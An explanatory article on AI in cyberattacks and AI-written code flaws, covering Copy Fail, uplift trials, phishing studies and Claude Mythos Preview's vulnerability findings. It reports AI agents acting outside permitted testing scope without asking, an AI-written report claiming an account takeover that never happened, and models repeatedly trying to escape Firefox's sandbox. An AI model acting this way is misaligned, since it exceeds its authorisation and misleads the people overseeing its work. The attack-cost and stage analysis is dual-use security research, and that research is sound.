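# AI in cyberattacks and the security of AI-written code

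## Software flaws, intrusions and the two ways AI affects them

Computer security is the work of preventing people from reading, changing or disabling computers and data without permission. Artificial intelligence affects it in two ways. Attackers can use AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in software faster and more cheaply than they could by hand. Programmers use much the same models to write software, and some of the code the models produce has weaknesses. Both problems begin with mistakes in programs, and people often confuse them, but a company could be badly harmed by either one without the other.

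### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. The main dates in the history of Copy Fail, a recent Linux vulnerability, are all public.

Linux is a free operating system that runs on a large share of the world's servers, and the kernel is its core. In 2017 developers changed the kernel to speed up part of its encryption work. According to Computing's *Nine-year-old high-severity Linux bug discovered*, the change accidentally blurred the boundary between file data that a program may only read and memory that it may write to. As a result, anyone with an ordinary account on a machine could take full control of it. The flaw went unreported for nine years.

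Mistakes of this kind are a normal by-product of writing software. *A method to assess forgivable vs unforgivable vulnerabilities*, a paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists two estimates from the code-scanning company Coverity, of 0.76 and 1 defect per thousand lines of code. It also cites a finding by Hatton and colleagues (2017) that the amount of source code in systems doubles about every three and a half years. If programmers keep making mistakes at the same rate, the number of defects doubles too. Many defects only make a program crash or give a wrong answer. Defects matter for security when they give somebody access or powers they should not have.

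Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel* (2026) reports that Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found Copy Fail using the firm's AI-driven tool for analysing source code. Lee reported it to the Linux kernel security team on 23 March 2026. Copy Fail was then a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix yet. UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026), an alert to the university's staff, gives the later dates. The kernel's developers had a fix in place on 1 April, the flaw received its catalogue number on 22 April, and the public announcement came on 29 April. A working exploit was public within 24 hours of the announcement, and attacks had been reported by 30 April.

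Five weeks of silence between the report and the announcement is customary, though it may look like negligence. The finder of a flaw and the maker of the software commonly agree on an embargo, during which nobody publishes the flaw while the maker works on a fix. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) include the embargo among the usual elements of a disclosure policy, though the programme imposes no particular policy.

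The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and people also use the abbreviation for a single entry, such as CVE-2026-31431, the entry for Copy Fail. Each entry's number lets a software maker in one country and a hospital's IT department in another be sure that they mean the same flaw. The program authorises many organisations, including software makers, open-source projects, research firms and national response teams, to assign numbers within an agreed scope and write the accompanying records.

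The catalogue's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read data, alter it, or block access to it. An insecure factory setting usually counts, but a stolen laptop or a program written to be malicious does not. The catalogue therefore lists only mistakes that people have found and made public. It is a poor guide to the number of attacks, since a flaw can have a CVE number even if nobody has ever used it in an attack.

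Once the maker issues a fix, a zero-day becomes a known vulnerability. By the definition in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment, attackers who want to exploit a known vulnerability have to find systems that their owners have not updated. Copy Fail shows that the distinction can be blurry in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's headline called it a zero-day four weeks after the Linux kernel's developers had fixed it, which was wrong by the NCSC's definition. But most people get Linux from distributions, packaged versions that other organisations maintain, rather than straight from the kernel's developers. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, a security company's guide to the flaw, noted that some major distributions had not yet shipped the update. Their users had no ready way to fix the flaw.

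An update protects a machine only once somebody installs it. Until then, the flaw remains open and is more dangerous than before, because it is now publicly known. The exposure window is the time during which a working exploit exists and a system is still unpatched. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) reports that undisclosed flaws sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, so mostly well-funded attackers used them. Once such a flaw became public, others built reusable attacks, sometimes within days, and exploiting it became common.

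Attackers exploit both new and old flaws. The NCSC (2023) and its allies found that in 2022 attackers exploited older vulnerabilities more than recently disclosed ones. By late 2024 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, was calling routine use of zero-days "the new normal". According to a figure cited in *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), attackers first exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch exists. Even with that average, many attacks can still target flaws that are years old.

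### From a flaw to an intrusion

A vulnerability causes harm only when someone exploits it, and exploiting it is usually one of several steps in an intrusion. The attacker chooses a target and learns about it, gets in, moves through the network to reach more systems, and then takes or damages data. The NCSC divides the same process at slightly different points, into "survey", "delivery", "breach" and "affect". The last stage covers both spreading through the network and achieving the attacker's goal.

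Copy Fail lets an attacker who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it, but it would not get anyone into a network. Even a flaw with a high severity score (Copy Fail's was 7.8 out of 10) may not be enough for a serious intrusion. Such an intrusion often needs more than one weakness, and a defender who fixes one of them may stop the rest of the attack.

Many intrusions involve no software flaw. The NCSC names two other sources of weakness: user errors and legitimate features that attackers misuse. An attacker who guesses a password, or persuades an employee to reveal it, gets in through software that is working as intended, so better code would not have stopped them.

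Some attackers scan the internet and attack whoever is exposed, and the NCSC advises every organisation with an internet connection to expect this. Preparing a targeted attack can take months, and that human labour limits how many such attacks anyone can mount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, identifies human involvement as a bottleneck that full automation would remove. It also describes AI systems as already useful at several stages of an attack. They have been notably good at finding vulnerabilities and writing code, according to the report, but less reliable at carrying out long sequences of steps.

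### Agents, frontier models and open-weight models

How much of the work AI can take over depends on the kind of AI. A chatbot that only answers questions can explain an error message or draft an email. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can run a program, read the result and decide what to try next without a person typing each instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case from November 2025 in which an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

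A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic. The model can work as an agent, and Anthropic reports that it can identify zero-days in code and turn them into working exploits. The New Zealand agency says it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some of them in major operating systems and web browsers. The agency also points out that software developers can use the same ability to check their own code before releasing it.

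Who has this capability depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Many frontier models run only on computers that the developer controls or contracts for, which gives the developer a chance to detect misuse and cut off an account. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and its developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use. Misuse is therefore harder to prevent and trace, a point from the international assessment that IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* highlights.

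In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, warned that defenders could no longer safely assume that the AI models available to hostile actors were many months behind the frontier. The agency said researchers had shown that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries, as iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reported. How much that proves depends on how much help the smaller models had, because it is far easier to recognise a flaw in a passage of code that somebody has already singled out than to find it among millions of lines.

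### AI-assisted attacks and AI-written flaws

An AI-assisted attack is one in which the attacker uses AI, regardless of who or what wrote the targeted software. An AI-written flaw is a vulnerability that a model introduced when writing code, regardless of who exploits it or how. Either can occur without the other, since a person can exploit an AI-written flaw without using AI, and an attacker can use an AI agent against code that people wrote decades ago.

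AI changed the attacker's side of the work in a case that Google's threat intelligence group made public in May 2026. According to *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026), hackers had used AI both to find a zero-day and to exploit it, and Google knew of no earlier case.

Official warnings are mostly about AI being used to find and exploit existing flaws. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, spoke of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". His concern, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, was that AI now makes it possible to find and exploit, on a much larger scale, vulnerabilities that everyone had tolerated for too long. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. As a rough comparison,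 the NCSC's 2016 paper reported that the main US database disclosed nearly 8,000 verified flaws across all software in a whole year. According to Martin, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The large number of discoveries is evidence that AI finds flaws, but the people using it to find them may be defenders, as in the case of Copy Fail.

The example of an AI-written flaw is a smaller incident, at a security firm that had used AI to write a decoy system for attracting attackers and recording what they do. The code trusted data that any visitor could set, and an attacker exploited this. Static analysis, the automatic inspection of code for known kinds of flaw without running it, had missed the problem. Little harm resulted, but security professionals had also let the flaw through, and the attacker did not need AI to exploit it. Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, treats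 the incident as a sign of what wider use of AI coding may bring.

AI could increase the number of vulnerabilities even if models made mistakes no more often than people do. The number of defects grows with the amount of code, and people will produce more code when a tool makes it easier to write. SecurityWeek cites a figure from the web-hosting company Hostinger that 90% of developers were regularly using at least one AI tool at work as of January 2026.

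Both effects can occur in one incident if an attacker uses AI to find a flaw that an AI wrote. The attack on Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, comes close. On 21 August 2025 a contributor added a flawed piece of automation to the project. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) reports an estimate that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had generated it. The next day the Nx team saw a public post pointing out the danger and removed the code, but only from the main version. *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack* recounts that the flaw remained in an outdated copy, where an attacker used it on 24 August. The attacker obtained the credential for publishing Nx and, on 26 and 27 August, published eight malicious releases, which remained available for about five hours and twenty minutes.

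At this later stage, after getting in, the attacker used AI to search for sensitive files. The malicious releases ran the search through AI coding assistants already on victims' computers, then copied secrets to a public website. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, this is likely one of the first documented cases of its kind. A model probably wrote the flaw, but there is no sign that AI found the way in, and the attacker hardly needed it to because a public post had described the flaw.

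SecurityWeek reports that Theori, which discovered Copy Fail, ran its AI tool on applications written by other AI tools to measure how often and where weaknesses appeared. An attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses in somebody else's application.

Attacks on AI systems themselves are a third subject. Companies increasingly connect models to their data and machinery, and an attacker who manipulates a model may gain access to whatever it can access. The NCSC treats this as an additional route into an organisation, separate from using AI to carry out an intrusion.

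## How AI changes the speed, cost and skill an attack requires

Most people who use the internet come to no serious harm in any given year, although many take few precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this is because attacks cost money, and an attacker who targets everybody has to make a profit across all attempts, including the failures. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than they are worth. AI matters to attackers largely because it lowers costs of this kind.

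### When an attack pays

For a criminal, an attack pays when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. (Spies and saboteurs have budgets too, but it is harder to put a price on what they gain.)

Some attacks take about the same effort however many people they reach, like a scam email sent to a million addresses, while others take effort for every victim. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who works on victims one at a time reaches far fewer of them, and so has to pick people who are worth much more than average and whose wealth is visible to outsiders. Language models weaken that constraint because they can do much of the work on each victim. For example, many dog owners post about their dogs, and a model can read those posts to tailor a scam to each owner.

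The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a criminal could extort £20,000 from a small firm, and 2 attempts in 100 succeed. An attempt is then worth £400 on average. If it takes two days of skilled work at £500 a day, the criminal loses an average of £600 per attempt and leaves small firms alone. If an AI agent does the same work for £50, the criminal makes an average of £350 per attempt, and would still make £150 if the agent succeeded half as often.

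The smallest gain that makes an attack worthwhile is its cost divided by its chance of success. In the example, this threshold is £50,000 by hand and £2,500 with the agent, so every firm that would pay a sum between the two is now worth attacking, even though its security hasn't changed.

Cheap attempts can still lose money if the attacker cannot tell who is worth attacking. If only one firm in a hundred has anything to extort, the average attempt in the example brings in £4, so an attacker who spends £50 on each one loses money. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that attackers need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of attacks or an efficient way to find viable targets in a large population.

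The same reasoning applies to software. Writing an exploit is mostly a one-off cost, which the attacker recovers from everyone who runs the vulnerable program. That favours attacking Windows over an app with a few hundred users, even though the app is probably less well protected. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicted that language models would make exploits for such little-used software much cheaper to find, and that attacking it could soon be profitable. Its users could then lose the protection that obscurity has given them to some extent.

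### What limits the attacker at each stage

An attacker begins by learning what systems the target runs, who works there and what those people do. Reading time limits how much of this a human can do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. At this first stage, the uses included looking up published vulnerabilities and researching a target's infrastructure and staff. An attacker can spend the time AI saves on more targets. But a model can summarise only what somebody has published or leaked, so it would miss an unwritten practice, such as one accountant approving large payments by telephone.

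Next the attacker has to get in, often by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks someone into clicking a link or giving up a password. A message written for one particular person (spear phishing) works better than a generic one but takes longer to write. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a test of whether AI could do the research and the writing. As *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) describes the design, a tool gathered public information about each target, compiled a profile and used it to write the email. There were 101 participants in four groups:

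| Emails | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic scam emails from existing databases | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with small human edits | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, one person's click changes the group's click rate by roughly four percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between AI and the experts. The large difference was between generic emails, with a 12% click rate, and personal ones, with 54%, and the experts achieved it without AI. AI brings the cost of a personal email closer to that of a generic one.

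In a user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants gave AI-written emails that drew on public social media data an average realism rating of 4.17, against 3.77 for samples of real phishing. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it (a correlation of −0.49). Participants knew they were rating emails, so their opinions are weaker evidence than clicks. AI also reduces the skill an attacker needs by removing translation and spelling mistakes, which often give phishing away, according to the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024).

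The other common way in is to exploit a software flaw, which takes expertise and time. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 security challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was lowest at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%) and highest at avoiding detection and attribution (40%). It failed at long tasks because it made small errors in commands or kept trying minor variations of an approach that was not working. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an early-2025 model, and agents have since become far better at exploiting vulnerabilities.

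Once inside a network, an attacker has to decide where to go next, and experience helps a lot. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Automation* with penetration testers, who are authorised to attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. They matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same network, which had an outward-facing zone and internal networks behind it. All 40 gained a foothold in the outer zone. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI went on to obtain findings on internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without it.

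The researchers also let the agent work alone. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average tester in either group, but never got into the internal network. It kept working on one application in the outer zone. A human participant who had started on the same application got stuck and told the agent to go back to a different one, which led into the internal network. The agents were also rather predictable, with 12 of the 13 successful AI users getting in through the same application.

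AI also made the testers more likely to act outside the permitted scope. The AI group took 505 actions against machines or networks outside it, and the other group took 8. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but 15 of the 20 AI users went out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 others. Sometimes the agent found a new network and began testing it without asking. Criminals have no permitted scope, but each unnecessary scan gives a defender another chance to notice them. Yu and colleagues did not measure detection, so how much this would hinder a real attacker is unknown.

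The last stage is taking or damaging data. An intruder may copy far more files than anyone has time to read, and a model can quickly pick out the valuable ones. A model can also report successes that didn't happen. In the same study, an AI-written report described an account takeover when nobody had reset the password or logged in. Expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of the AI group's claims, and the study's totals imply that they rejected about 19% of the claims from people working without AI. The difference in volume was larger, with 411 claims to check from the AI group and 139 from the other.

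### Bottlenecks

Making one stage of an attack easier helps the attacker only to the extent that the stage was limiting the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their framework around this point. They recruited ten offensive security experts from Google to estimate the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

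| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: learning about the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponisation: preparing the exploit and malicious software | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery: getting these to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation: making use of the weakness | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation: securing a lasting foothold | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control: directing the intrusion from outside | 6.4% | 3 |
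| Actions on objectives: taking or damaging data | 17.6% | 5 |

On these averages, an AI that did all of installation for free would reduce the cost of an attack by about 3%, while one that cut the cost of weaponisation by 90% would reduce it by about 32%. Further savings on weaponisation would then make very little difference, because it would account for only about 5% of the remaining cost. Reconnaissance would become the most expensive stage, at about 28%.

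The estimates come from a few people and from some of the most ambitious attacks on record, so they are a poor guide to a gang that steals passwords. They also assume an attacker with the skills of a typical Google security expert. For a beginner, a stage may be practically impossible, and then the chance of success matters more than the cost. To use invented figures again, a beginner with an 80% chance at each of two stages and a 1% chance at a third has a 0.64% chance of completing all three. Perfect help with both of the easier stages raises that to 1%, while help that raises the chance at the hardest stage to 50% brings it to 32%.

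The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI can reduce the steps and time needed for reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery and deception, but that defenders' work of checking alerts and installing patches is harder to speed up. That work often requires several teams to coordinate, and a careless patch can disrupt the systems it is supposed to protect. If this is right, attackers will benefit sooner than defenders even when both have the same models.

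### Trials with people

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more someone can do with AI than with the means they already have. Tests of a model alone do not measure uplift.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI on three simulated attacks, each running from start to finish. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

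Most of the results were too small or too noisy to be statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first few questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started, or gave them the confidence to continue, more than it helped them throughout. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model decline a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

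RAND published this on 28 May 2026, and within a month it was out of date as a guide to current tools. On 25 June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running two models available in April. The agent solved every challenge, taking less than an hour on each and costing less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours. The person running the agent supplied no meaningful security knowledge and did little except deal with hung processes.

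The later experiment used newer models, and an agent carried out the attack instead of a chatbot advising a person. The RAND results cannot separate the effects of these two changes, but a hacking contest suggests that using an agent matters. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest, in which players solve security puzzles to recover hidden pieces of text. Players had an AI assistant but often held it back by giving it vague instructions or too little context. Agents that directed themselves avoided this problem, and the best of them would have come second overall, at a cost of $96.32.

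This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, whose agent needed a person to get inside the network, but the tasks were different. A capture-the-flag puzzle has a definite answer, and an agent can tell when it has found it, whereas in an open-ended intrusion somebody has to notice when a promising line of attack is failing. Their comparison also rests on a single unaided run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a stronger model might have succeeded without help. Neither RAND's challenges nor the contest puzzles had defenders trying to stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need active defenders, because agents have become too good at attacking systems that nobody is actively defending.

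### Whether novices or experts gain more

Researchers disagree about who benefits most from AI, partly because they disagree about what to measure. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage from AI shrank as human expertise rose, with elite teams close to parity in some subjects. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest. Both can be right, because AI could help less experienced teams complete more challenges while making them 12.5% slower on average, according to MSP Channel's *AI vs. human*. A criminal with no deadline would probably accept being slower in order to succeed more often.

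The strongest evidence that AI helps novices more than experts comes from reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts on two challenges each, one with AI help and one without. AI raised the novices' comprehension by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained almost nothing, and the model's output sometimes misled them, particularly about vulnerabilities. However, a low score is easier to double than a high one, and breaking into a program takes more than understanding it.

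By contrast, The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* quotes the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse, who attributes the growing risk to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The contest that Tang and colleagues studied gives this some support. Experts wrote more detailed instructions and got better results, while novices tended to repeat the same request and hope for a better answer. But people who knew little about security and a lot about using AI also scored competitively, so the skill that mattered was partly skill in using AI.

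If an AI agent can finish the job alone, the user's skill hardly matters, and novices gain most because they could do so little before. Otherwise, the result depends on a person who can see what the agent has missed. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI; the best AI user scored 135. People without AI also found eleven serious weaknesses that no AI user found. The range of jobs an agent can finish has been growing quickly, which favours novices, so a trial of last year's models is weak evidence of who gains more now.

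Unskilled and expert attackers also threaten different victims. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to need someone else's ready-made code even to exploit a known vulnerability, and that an agent can now write and run it on demand. They think it reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already. Experts never needed that help, and they have more to gain from flaws that nobody has found yet.

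## Finding vulnerabilities with AI and the race to patch them

Software makers have long had automatic ways of looking for flaws. One of the most productive is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. But fuzzing reaches some parts of a program much better than others. According to *The zero-days are numbered*, a post by Firefox maker Mozilla, elite security researchers find what fuzzing misses by reading the source code and reasoning about it. Few people can do that well, and it takes them a long time, but language models can now do it too.

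This ability comes largely from being good at programming. To change a large program without breaking it, a programmer has to work out what each part assumes about the others, and many vulnerabilities are places where such an assumption is wrong. For example, one function may rely on another to check the length of an input when neither does. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it attributed the model's security abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

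Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) lists several things that AI tools can do and older code analysers could not. The tools can detect when a comment describes one behaviour and the code does another. They can also use knowledge of internet protocols and third-party libraries to spot code that misuses them, and can check code written for machines that the developers cannot run.

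### Four separate abilities

After a possible flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real. Then an attacker has to write an exploit, or a developer has to write a fix. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

Confirming that the flaws AI reported were real used to be the weak point. Mozilla's engineers tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk code and got too many false alarms to use them at scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the big improvement to letting a model write and run test cases. If a test crashes the browser, an engineer can reproduce the crash, and if it doesn't, the model can drop the idea. This works best for flaws that cause crashes. If a program shows someone a private file without crashing, somebody has to decide whether that person was supposed to see it.

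Exploiting a bug is harder still, because it requires taking control of the machine, not just causing a crash. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-step scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused 150–175 crashes at the lowest step, about 100 at the next and only one at the third, and neither took full control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest steps and took full control of ten programs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that the ability to take control was what worried Anthropic most.

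AI is less dependable at fixing vulnerabilities than at finding them. Keith Hoodlet co-wrote a study which found that half of the AI-generated patches it examined didn't work (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*). A patch can stop one test case from crashing the program without correcting the underlying mistake.

### What Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a restricted group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could search for flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. According to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of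 them high or critical, and its team thought the false-positive rate was lower than human testers'.

Outsiders cannot check the figure of ten thousand, because the partners were mostly searching their own software and the usual practice is to keep a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner.

More evidence is available for open-source software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms tried to reproduce a share of these and reassessed their severity. Of the 1,752 candidates rated high or critical that the firms (or, in a few cases, Anthropic) had assessed, 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic extrapolated from this to nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws,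 which is reasonable only if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public tally, which now includes findings by its other models. The May figures in this table are from The Decoder (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
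| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The top row is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities exist because it counts candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that a model produced, before anyone has looked at it. Not all reports are confirmed either. Of the 5,087 in November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without review by an outside firm.

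The Firefox results are easier to interpret, because Mozilla wrote and shipped the fixes. Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148, released in February 2026. Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

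The rise from 22 to 271 overstates how much better the newer model is, because Mozilla had also built its own search system in the meantime. Mozilla credits the rise to both its better techniques and better models. An attacker might also need to combine a flaw rated "high" with others. Mozilla bases the rating mainly on the kind of crash, usually without trying to write an exploit, and Firefox runs each website inside a sandbox that limits what malicious code can reach. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that an attacker would have had to combine the February flaws with others. According to Mozilla's logs, the models also tried many times to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

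### How the findings held up

The security writer Bruce Schneier was unimpressed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches. Anthropic's main explanation for the missing patches was that most of the 90-day period still lay ahead. That was fair in May but explains much less now. Even if all 629 patches in the November tally were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. (The exact share is uncertain, since Anthropic has removed duplicates from its totals and maintainers do not always announce a fix.)

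In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Eighteen flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also took the 245 withdrawn entries as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate. That inference is weaker, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits and relists it.

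The number of vulnerabilities AI finds depends heavily on what counts as one, as the results for curl show. In May, Mythos Preview examined 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. In November, the project received 45 more reports from an Anthropic scanning service. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The patch suggested for that last one would have created the vulnerability described in the report.

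Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, which is close to the true-positive rates that Anthropic publishes. But the maintainers judged only 11% of the 45 to be vulnerabilities, which shows that a model can correctly identify faulty code and still be wrong that anyone could exploit it. Other projects would probably confirm a larger share, because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability and few programs have had as much scrutiny.

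Stenberg also saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than its rivals. Tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over 8 to 10 months, including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledges that those tools went first, when there were more easy bugs to find. His finding is compatible with Anthropic's own measurements, in which the model's largest lead is in writing exploits, because the curl review did not test that ability. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, lists comparable systems from OpenAI and China's 360 Digital Security Group, and treats Mythos as one example of a capability that will spread.

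### Why fixing became the bottleneck

Until early 2026, maintainers complained mostly about AI reports that were nonsense. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one in which the faulty function did not exist and the reporter's evidence of a crash was made up. Such a report takes almost no effort to produce, but a maintainer has to read it carefully to be sure it is false. In February, the curl project stopped paying rewards for reports.

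Since the spring the made-up reports have almost disappeared, but the work has grown. A good report takes longer to assess than a bad one, from hours to days, though the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw. In July the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to recover. In October they made reports of low and medium severity public, hoping outsiders would help, though Stenberg concedes this gives attackers a little more time.

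Many projects have fewer people than curl, and *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) notes that many of them lack reliable funding for upkeep. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

Money helps a great deal with patching. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 to check their own software patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to their not having to go through volunteers and a disclosure process. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. In August, the company offered $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity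 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's scanning product can suggest patches, but a person has to approve each one.

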